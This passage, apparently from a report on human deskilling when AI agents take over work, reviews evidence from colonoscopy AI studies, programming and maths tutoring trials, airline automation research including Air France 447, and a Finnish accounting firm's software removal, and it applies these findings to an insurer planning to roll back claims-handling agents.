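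Another experiment in the same review tested 16 urologists on a robotic surgery simulator before and after six weeks away from it. Accuracy fell in the whole group, and fell more among the seven trainees than among the nine experts. This is better evidence that experience slows the loss, but the experiment was very small and short.

### Two studies of AI in colonoscopy

The experiments so far concern people who stopped using a skill altogether. With AI, people often keep working while software does part of the task, and the best evidence on this situation comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, an endoscopist looks for polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

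The Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), examined clinics that used AI for some colonoscopies and continued to do others without it. It compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unassisted examinations from the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026) also reports this drop in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

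*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the Norwegian researchers planned in advance. Each of 13 endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues classed endoscopists as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) |
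|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, using existing records | Planned trial with three phases in a fixed order |
| When the later unassisted work took place | While the clinics used AI for other patients | After the researchers had removed the AI |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all unassisted | 5,013, of which 3,274 unassisted |
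| Exposure to AI | Up to three months | 69 to 312 assisted examinations each |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma found | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more found |
| Unassisted result, before and after | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw no deskilling, but their result is still compatible with a sizeable loss. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The researchers calculated an 87% chance of detecting a five-point change, but for the benefit of using AI, not for a loss after removing it. The inexperienced group also did only 476 of the planned 688 examinations in the last phase.

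The rise among inexperienced endoscopists is misleading too. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all three had been among those with lower detection rates at the start. After adjustment for who did the examinations, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before (odds ratio 1.03).

The Polish study has a different weakness. It had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so other changes at the same time, such as heavier workloads or a different mix of patients, could have caused the fall. Sánchez regards findings from a single before-and-after study as a reason to investigate further, not an established effect.

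The two studies use different outcome measures, which could hide a loss of skill in Norway. The Polish measure is based on adenomas, which a laboratory must identify. The Norwegian measure includes only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, and endoscopists estimate size by eye in varying ways. If endoscopists who have relied on AI start to miss mainly the smallest growths, the Norwegian trial could not detect the loss, though the Polish study could.

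Timing may explain more of the difference between the studies. Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists who were still using AI for other patients, and who may have been used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI had gone, and suggest that deskilling may be temporary. For the experienced endoscopists, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average examination with AI, so a loss that lasted only a few weeks would barely show in the average. That average may not help an insurer that needs to know how its handlers will perform the day after it switches off its agents.

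The two studies are therefore compatible. The Polish study is evidence that experienced people can get worse at unassisted work within months of AI being introduced, while the Norwegian study is evidence against a large, lasting loss after limited exposure. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

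In both countries, endoscopists still handled the instrument, examined the bowel and decided what to remove, even while the AI was on. Claims handlers whose agents assess the whole file get much less practice. The colonoscopy studies are the closest available to a direct measurement of deskilling by AI, but they are likely to understate how much skill people lose when agents take over most of the work.

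### Newcomers who learn with AI

A before-and-after comparison can reveal skill loss among experienced staff but not never-skilling, where newcomers fail to acquire the skill at all, because newcomers have no earlier performance to compare against. To detect it, researchers have to compare people who learn with AI to similar people who learn without it.

In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations while they used AI, up from 31.9%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers took the AI away. The average examination in the last phase came about 17 months after the average one in the first, and trainees might be expected to improve over that time. If they would have improved without AI, ending at about the rate they started with was a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether trainees at this stage keep improving, and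 the trial had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a trial at Anthropic, published in January 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned the programmers to complete Trio tasks with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

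The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code, the skill a programmer needs most when checking an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

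How the programmers used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. Those who had it write the code and moved on scored worst, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored about as well as people without AI. This comparison is weaker because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have closed after months of using the library at work.

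*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an earlier field experiment with similar results. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics either with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, or with ordinary materials. Compared with students using ordinary materials, those using a standard chat version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Those using a version designed to give hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

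These trials are good evidence that people learn less from a task when an AI supplies the answers, and that the design of the tool can prevent much of the harm. They don't measure skill decay, because the participants were learning something new. They also covered only assistants that help a person who is still doing the task. An agent that completes the whole claim gives a newcomer even less to learn from, so the effect is plausibly larger.

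Other trials measure only current performance, though they are easily mistaken for evidence about skill. In one that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% when diagnosing written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The doctors who used GPT-4 took no later test without it. A company that reports higher productivity among staff who use AI has also measured only current performance.

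Deskilled experts and newcomers who never learned the work pose different problems for a rollback, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. De Andres Crespo and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten junior surgeons needed significantly fewer practice sessions to regain their earlier level on a simulator than they had needed to reach it. A refresher might therefore be enough for an experienced handler, but a newcomer who has only ever approved the agents' decisions needs the original training, from someone who still knows how to give it.

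### Choosing a cautious estimate

An insurer can start by sorting its handlers by what they have done in the past six months. It doesn't need to estimate decay for handlers who regularly settle whole claims without the agents, because their recent work shows how well they perform. Handlers who used to settle claims but now only approve or check them should count as out of practice, however many files they look at, because, as Bainbridge argues, monitoring a task does not maintain the skill of doing it. Handlers who joined after the agents arrived should count as untrained in any step they have never done alone.

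The six-month limit is a judgement rather than a research finding. In Main and Anderson's review, high-risk clinical skills begin to decline at six months. People lost half of their trained accuracy in movement skills after about the same time. Resuscitation skills can fade after four months, so a shorter limit makes sense for rare and difficult work, such as a claim for a life-changing injury.

The insurer needs to estimate how much skill its out-of-practice handlers have lost. The share of training gains that people keep is easier to use for this than an effect size, because the insurer can apply it to its own records. Suppose that, before the insurer began using the agents, new recruits made 12 wrong decisions per 100 claims and took 80 minutes over each claim, while trained handlers made 2 and took 30 minutes. If the handlers kept the same shares of their gains in accuracy and speed after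 a year as the microsurgery students did, they would now make about 5 wrong decisions per 100 claims and take 42 minutes over each. In a seven-hour day, each handler would settle 10 claims instead of 14.

A cautious manager would use the lower ends of the students' confidence intervals. At those values, handlers would make nine or ten wrong decisions per 100 claims and take 50 minutes per claim, or about eight claims a day. Both estimates exceed the insurer's limit of two errors, so the manager would conclude that handlers need either a refresher before they work unsupervised or someone to check their decisions during the first weeks.

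The percentages come from students stitching silicone tubes, and the other numbers are invented. Experienced handlers may well have kept more of their skill. But overestimating what they kept is the worse mistake, because the insurer would discover it only after it had withdrawn an unsafe AI and the queue had started to grow. Underestimating it means paying for a refresher that some handlers didn't need.

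Individuals also vary around the average. In the Norwegian trial, three of the six experienced endoscopists found fewer polyps after the AI than before it, and three found more. Some of this was probably luck. If an endoscopist's true detection rate stays at 30%, the rates in two batches of 100 examinations can easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. For the same reason, an insurer that retests each handler on 20 old claims will learn something about the team but very little about which handlers are out of practice.

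Asking staff how confident they feel can't replace testing them. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe a study of 38 trainee surgeons who had spent time away from patients to do research. Of four procedures, the trainees felt most confident about inserting a urinary catheter, but that confidence fell after they tried it on a simulator.

If there were a published curve showing how quickly people lose skill at office work after AI agents take it over, most of this guesswork would be unnecessary. To draw one, researchers would have to test the same employees without AI at several points after the agents took over, and compare them with similar employees who had kept doing the work by hand. The studies described here do only parts of this. The 1998 analysis covers breaks of many lengths but mixes different people and tasks. The colonoscopy studies test professionals, but at only one point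 after the AI arrived or left. The trials of generative AI test people within hours or weeks. Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer, though in a very different job.

Even a good curve would cover only part of the loss. While the agents settle claims, the insurer changes its policies, garages raise their prices and courts decide new cases. A handler who returns after two years may remember everything she once knew and still get claims wrong, because some of it is out of date.

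## What aviation learned about keeping manual skills

Airline pilots have worked for decades the way claims handlers are now starting to. Software does most of the flying, and the pilots watch it and take over when it fails. A flight simulator reproduces nearly the whole job, so researchers can switch the software off and measure how well pilots fly without it. The automation in these studies follows fixed rules and is much narrower than an AI agent. But like an agent, it takes over whole stages of the work, whereas the colonoscopy software only drew boxes on a screen.

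### Flying by hand and keeping track

Pilots forget some skills much faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at the mental work, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the plane's position. US rules on how recently a pilot must have flown follow the same pattern. A pilot without passengers can still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly under the more demanding rules for instrument flight after six months.

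Those pilots had stopped flying, but today's airline pilots fly constantly while software does much of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how this affects their skills by testing 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA. They had an average of 17,844 flying hours.

The researchers varied which systems the pilots could use. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director shows which way to steer, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow it. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the plane's progress along it and sets up each new leg. Each pilot flew into Memphis, which most of them had never done, with a copilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

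The table gives some of the results without automation. The first two rows count three assignments per pilot, and the others count pilots.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course by hand during the arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned altitude by hand during the arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Tuning the radio beacon used for navigation | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
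| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Holding altitude when one altimeter was faulty | 12 of 16 |
| Working out that a heading indicator was faulty | 7 of 16 |

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, even though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They made more speed and altitude errors on the arrival when flying by hand than when using the autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance.

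People can perform worse with part of an automated system switched off than with all of it off. While climbing away from an abandoned approach, pilots missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but in only 2 of 32 with both off. Based on similar errors earlier in the flight, Casner and colleagues suspected that the automatic throttle worked badly without the autopilot or that pilots misunderstood it.

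The pilots did much worse at navigation. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they stopped checking the chart and lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the flight without a navigation error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this mentally is "flat-out intellectual work".

Pilots also struggled with faulty instruments. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. The researchers then blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so that every speed display was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, which means the wings are close to losing lift. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, but the others had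 between four and 13.

Pilots who said they practised recognising puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures, which would leave pilots no better prepared for an unfamiliar one.

The study was small, with 16 volunteer pilots, and nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation. Some of the navigation errors may reflect an unfamiliar airport and an unhelpful copilot more than lost skill. But all 16 said they had learned to navigate by radio beacon in training, and none still practised it.

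About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and less careful pilots may have both daydreamed more and made more mistakes. Casner and colleagues also doubt that training can make people better at watching a system that seldom fails, which was Bainbridge's objection to relying on people to monitor automation.

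### Recent practice and total experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested whether long experience protects pilots against losing skill. The 66 Boeing 737 pilots in the study came from one airline and had between 500 and 17,900 hours of experience. They flew a simulated approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. At the last moment they could not see the runway and had to climb away.

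An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. A second examiner from outside the airline independently rated 16 of the flights, and the two agreed on all but one. None of the pilots had failed the two-day licence check they had just taken, so the check had not identified the weaker ones.

That timing probably also made the pilots look better than usual, since they had just spent hours in the simulator. An earlier study described by Flight Safety Foundation used "first look" data, from manoeuvres that pilots flew without a briefing. The pilots performed below the certification standard and overrated their own skills.

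In Ebbatson's study, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept their airspeed steadier. The number of approaches accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation (a correlation of −0.44). Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of how well the pilots flew. Years spent flying older, less automated airliners affected how pilots moved the controls but not how accurately they followed the flight path.

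Ebbatson found that recent practice was significantly related to 12 of 74 measures of performance, when chance alone would produce about four. The relationship is therefore probably real, but it isn't strong. It also may not be entirely causal, because pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more. Some pilots told Ebbatson that they faced a "catch 22", because switching off the automation risked errors and extra work, while leaving it on let their skills fade.

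*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reduced this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. A European airline's roster department randomly selected the 126 pilots for the experiment. Long-haul crews get very little practice because they fly few but long trips and share the landings, as the sample's figures in *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) show.

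| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The pilots flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director had failed, but the automatic throttle still worked. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, even though they had more flight hours at each rank. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or years since flight school.

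The two fleets also flew different aircraft, so the pilots used different simulators. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, but they accept that the aircraft could explain part of the difference. Even so, two studies with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. Both measured how precisely pilots followed a path, a kind of skill that Casner's pilots had mostly kept. Long-haul crews may therefore have lost more of the mental skills, which neither study tested directly.

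### Air France flight 447

The most famous accident in this debate involved the same fault that Casner later gave his pilots. On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed two years later.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, while two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet and the captain was resting outside the cockpit. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The other copilot told him several times to descend.

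The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by then the pilots' own inputs had become the danger. At 2:10:51 a stall warning started and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose so that air flows smoothly over the wings again, but the copilot kept raising it. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

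The warning then became misleading. The plane was at such a steep angle to the airflow that the computers treated the speed readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the copilot did lower the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

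According to the BEA, the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it and never diagnosed the stall. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the same about the two copilots. The crew failed more in understanding the situation than in handling the aircraft, although one copilot's inputs were also rough and excessive.

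*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) cites the accident as a case in which skill degradation was a key factor. But the line it quotes from the BEA's report lists "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the contributing causes. Pilots can't lose a skill they were never taught, so this is closer to never-skilling than to skill decay. The BEA's account also has no measurement of how well these pilots flew by hand earlier in their careers.

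Lack of recent practice may still have played some part. The copilot who was not flying had 6,547 hours of experience but had made only two landings in the previous 30 days, about as many as the long-haul first officers in the Munich experiment. Before this trip he had last landed an A330 in early March, and he had flown the outward leg to keep his qualification valid. That met the rule on recent experience, but landings don't prepare a pilot to handle a plane at 35,000 feet without speed readings.

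The captain had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the latest training season, and he was a few steps away. But his practice was of little use, because by the time he came back the plane was already in a deep stall and he did not know how it had got there. An experienced person who is available but not following the work can be almost as unable to help as one who has left.

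Other causes had nothing to do with the pilots' skill. OHS Online's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports that the BEA described the icing as "known but misunderstood" in the industry and found that the failure had startled the copilots. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the cockpit had no direct display of the angle between wing and airflow, and that the European regulator had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to require airlines to replace the probes.

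On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, overturning their 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the "causal chain" behind the pilots' actions, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

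The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation wears skills away over time, but much better evidence of how hard it is to take over suddenly. The fault that switched off the autopilot also removed information the pilots needed to fly without it, and a person who has been watching the automation needs time to understand the situation. Half of Casner's pilots had trouble with the same fault even though they expected some kind of test.

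### What regulators did

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, including some on pilot training and cockpit design. IATA, the airlines' trade association, later recommended that pilots practise manual flying regularly. Veitch and colleagues quote IATA's warning that continuous use of automation "could lead to degradation" of a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. Airlines do not have to follow such alerts.

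Three years later the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, examined whether pilots were getting this practice. The audit concluded that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand and lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well they did it. It also found that the FAA had not ensured that airlines' training focused enough on manual skills.

In 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular on managing the flight path that covers hand-flying, supervision of the automation and monitoring by the second pilot together. According to the summary in Vaishya and Vaish's *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026), the FAA's alerts and circulars tell pilots to keep up their manual skills, stay mentally involved and check that the automation's actions are reasonable. That last part fits Casner's finding that his pilots needed more help with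 thinking than with steering.

There is little evidence on whether these measures improved pilots' flying. If the FAA did not know how often pilots flew by hand, it had no baseline against which to measure the effect of its alert. Accident figures can't show whether the measures worked either, because fatal accidents are rare and the industry changed its speed sensors as well as its training after flight 447. The simulator studies support regular practice, but they compare pilots who happened to practise different amounts. To test the policy, an airline would have to assign some crews to more hand-flying and compare them with the rest.

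The pandemic groundings of 2020 kept many pilots at home for months. Like the pilots in the 1971 study, they had stopped flying altogether, so data on their return would help an insurer that expects to call back former employees more than one whose staff have stayed to supervise the agents.

### How far the comparison with office work holds

A claims handler who has supervised agents for two years differs from an airline pilot in several ways that affect a rollback.

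| | Airline pilot | Claims handler |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | At the controls on every flight | May have changed jobs or left |
| Proof of competence | A licence, regular checks and limits on time away | Possibly no test of working without the agents |
| Place to practise | A simulator | Live claims, or old ones |
| Time to take over | Seconds | Hours or days |
| Work waiting | One aircraft | Every open claim |
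| Sign of a mistake | Often an alarm within seconds | Often a complaint weeks later, or nothing |

Taking over from automation is easier for a claims handler than for a pilot because the handler has more time. The crew of Air France flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, which left no time for a refresher course. When an insurer has a week, a refresher course can work well.

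Mistakes are harder to notice when feedback is slow. A pilot who drifts off course can see the needle move and steer back, while a claims handler who misremembers a policy exclusion may wrongly refuse dozens of claims before anyone objects. An insurer therefore can't rely on out-of-practice staff to notice their own mistakes, and someone has to check a sample of their decisions from the first day.

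The largest difference is in staffing. When an autopilot fails, the aircraft still has a full crew, because the law and the design of the cockpit require one. Aviation's rules maintain the skills of people who are already in place, so studies of pilots can't help an insurer estimate how many more handlers it needs.

Within these limits, the findings suggest that years of service are a poor guide for choosing the insurer's fallback team. Among licensed pilots who were all still flying, recent practice predicted performance and total hours did not. This agrees with the finding that occasional use slows the loss of movement skills. The studies do not show that a novice who has handled a few recent claims would do better than a veteran, because even the least experienced pilots in them had finished their training.

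Claims work also relies mostly on the kind of skill that Casner's pilots had lost. Settling a claim by hand means remembering which documents are outstanding, which step comes next and whether an estimate looks wrong. An agent that keeps track of all this does for handlers what the flight management computer did for the pilots. Handlers who return to manual work may therefore still be able to use the old software and write a good letter, but miss a deadline or skip a check. A test that covers only the final decision on a tidy file would not reveal this.

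Practice with prompts is a weak substitute for practice without them. Casner and colleagues concluded that steering by hand while following the flight director's cues probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument reading sharp. A handler who edits an agent's draft decision is also following a prompt, even if she types the words herself, so it makes sense to count as manual practice only the claims she works out before seeing the agent's answer. Vaishya and Vaish propose the same order for trainee surgeons, who would make their own diagnosis before comparing it with the AI's. Their editorial reports no trial of the idea.

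What people practise matters as well as how often. The copilot on flight 447 had made the landings he needed to stay qualified, and some of Casner's pilots had rehearsed instrument faults but did no better on new ones. An insurer that requires each handler to settle ten claims a month by hand could find that everyone chooses easy claims, such as those for spoiled food. The requirement should name the kinds of claim that the fallback has to cover, including a few awkward ones that change each time.

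Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines could move pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying so that they practice as part of their normal work. An insurer could similarly rotate handlers through a small team that settles claims without AI agents. It can also build a rough simulator from closed files whose outcomes it knows, provided that the handlers haven't seen them before.

Pilots also have the advantage of charts and emergency procedures, on paper or in the cockpit, that their employers have to keep current. The crew of flight 447 had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but did not realise that they needed it, and many of the pilots who got lost on the way into Memphis had the right chart in front of them. Claims handlers returning to manual work may know exactly which procedure they need but find that the latest version describes a process the insurer abandoned two years ago.

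## Documentation, unwritten knowledge and the lessons of outsourcing

When a manual describes a process that is no longer used, staff have to relearn the work from whatever is left, such as old files, colleagues who remember it, or the supplier. A Finnish accounting firm had to do this after 2015. It had removed ordinary accounting software, not an AI agent, but the software had taken over a whole piece of professional work, as AI claims agents do.

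### The accounting firm that removed its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The unnamed firm has nearly 1,000 employees and does bookkeeping for other companies.

The software handled fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, a company may depreciate a machine by one amount in its accounts and by another in its tax return. If it writes off €10,000 in its accounts and €15,000 for tax, for example, the accountant has to record the €5,000 difference, assign it to the right asset and carry it forward. If nobody does this for several years, the books no longer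 match and the cause is hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

The software calculated both amounts and filled in a form that looked exactly like the tax office's. It also drafted answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The 2018 paper reports that the firm used it for more than a decade, while the 2023 paper dates its adoption to 2008, which implies seven years of use.

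The firm had appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. The software also had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it. One recalled paying little attention in the internal training because the software already took account of the new rules. The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

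In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system for the whole company. The accountants told the managers which features they wanted, but could not ask for functions they did not know existed. The managers left out the function that assigned the depreciation differences to assets, calling it a "luxury feature". The key user, who disagreed with dropping the software, left soon afterwards.

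Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been assigning the differences. According to the 2018 paper, this went on for two years, though it quotes an accountant who recalled noticing after one. Nothing had alerted the staff to the missing step, because the new system had been running normally and the reports had gone out.

To recover, the accountants studied the tax rules and the old software's manual. They copied its tax form into a spreadsheet to work out how the software had calculated its figures, and looked up long-standing clients in an old installation that still opened. They solved difficult cases together and wrote new manuals. The firm sent them on chamber of commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. It also paid the software supplier's consultants, who reconstructed the missing differences and produced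 correct reports. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Neither paper estimates what the recovery cost. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The accounting manager was glad his staff understood the work again, but he still wanted more automation because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin.

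The evidence comes from a small number of people. Only three of those interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, four of whom had lost skills themselves. The researchers arrived after the firm had removed the software, so they relied on people's memories and could not compare the accountants' skills before and after. One accountant had never done this work by hand before the software came, so hers is a case of never-skilling rather than lost skill. Even fully skilled accountants would have had more work without the software. But the most useful finding doesn't depend on measuring skill. The staff did not know that a required step existed, and people outside the firm had to point out the result of missing it.

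### How reliance turned into lost skill

The firm had at least partly foreseen the problem but did not prevent it. To explain why, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use system dynamics, a way of modelling causes that feed back on one another. They start from a pattern called "shifting the burden", in which staff can make a laborious task easier in two ways. They can do it attentively and slowly get better at it, or they can hand it to software and get relief immediately.

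Because the software was accurate, the accountants relied on it more and more and became complacent. They stopped following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. Their skills faded or never developed, so doing the task by hand would have been harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

A second feedback loop involved managers, who saw no reason to insist on training because the software had improved the firm's performance. They encouraged accountants other than the key user to attend outside courses but did not require it, and never assessed what those accountants knew about fixed assets. The software's explanation function may have made matters worse, because the accountants felt safe not looking at the reasoning when they knew they could look it up if needed.

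The model explains why skill declines but can't predict how fast, because the researchers built it from interviews at one firm. Lack of time, as well as complacency, could explain the accountants' behaviour. One said people are too busy to look into things unless they have to, which suggests a sensible use of limited time. Both explanations probably apply at the firm, and they call for different remedies. An insurer could counter complacency by asking handlers to justify some of the agents' decisions, but if the problem is time, it would have to set aside paid hours for settling claims by hand.

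### When an organisation forgets

An organisation can get worse at a task even if no individual forgets anything, because staff leave and others replace them. Economists call this *organisational forgetting*, meaning that a firm's production experience loses value over time unless new production renews it.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* measured forgetting in the production of the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed supplied the working hours for each of the 250 aircraft. At first the hours fell as workers gained experience, and aircraft number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours began to rise, even though the total number of aircraft Lockheed had built kept growing. Meanwhile, annual output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft.

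Benkard's model treats experience as a stock that shrinks every month and grows with each aircraft:

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E(t) is the firm's experience in month t, q is the number of aircraft it built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, which leaves 0.96¹², or 61%, of the original experience after twelve months. He also estimated that each doubling of experience cut the hours per aircraft by 35% to 40%. By these estimates, a plant that built nothing for a year would need roughly 36% to 43% more hours for its next aircraft.

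He attributes the loss largely to staff turnover. When Lockheed increased production after laying people off, it often could not get the same workers back. A union agreement also gave existing staff first claim on vacancies, so filling one job could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Lockheed also built a shorter version of the aircraft in the same plants, and experience with one version counted only about 70% towards the other. Practice on pet insurance claims would therefore probably prepare an insurer's staff only partly for claims about burst pipes.

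Other economists think that firms forget much less. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis describes a study that re-examined the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Around a strike, production costs rose slightly and then quickly returned to their usual level. Supervisors had taken the strikers' places, which would have kept the company's knowledge in use. But strikers usually come back, so a strike is a milder test than redundancies.

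Research on American shipyards in the Second World War has produced a similar dispute. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. His data let him allow for changes in what the yards were building, which matters because a yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours of work, and this can look like forgetting.

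An insurer therefore cannot safely assume that it loses 39% of its experience every year. The way economists measure the loss is more useful than the figure itself. If the insurer regularly has staff settle a few claims by hand and records the hours per correct decision, the result will reflect faded skills, departed colleagues and outdated procedures together. A test of individual handlers would mainly show faded skills.

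### Fogbank

Lockheed and the shipyards kept building, but the US nuclear weapons programme completely stopped making one material, code-named Fogbank, and later had to start again. This classified material is used in the W76 warhead, which the US Navy carries on its Trident missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, decided to resume production so that it could refurbish them.

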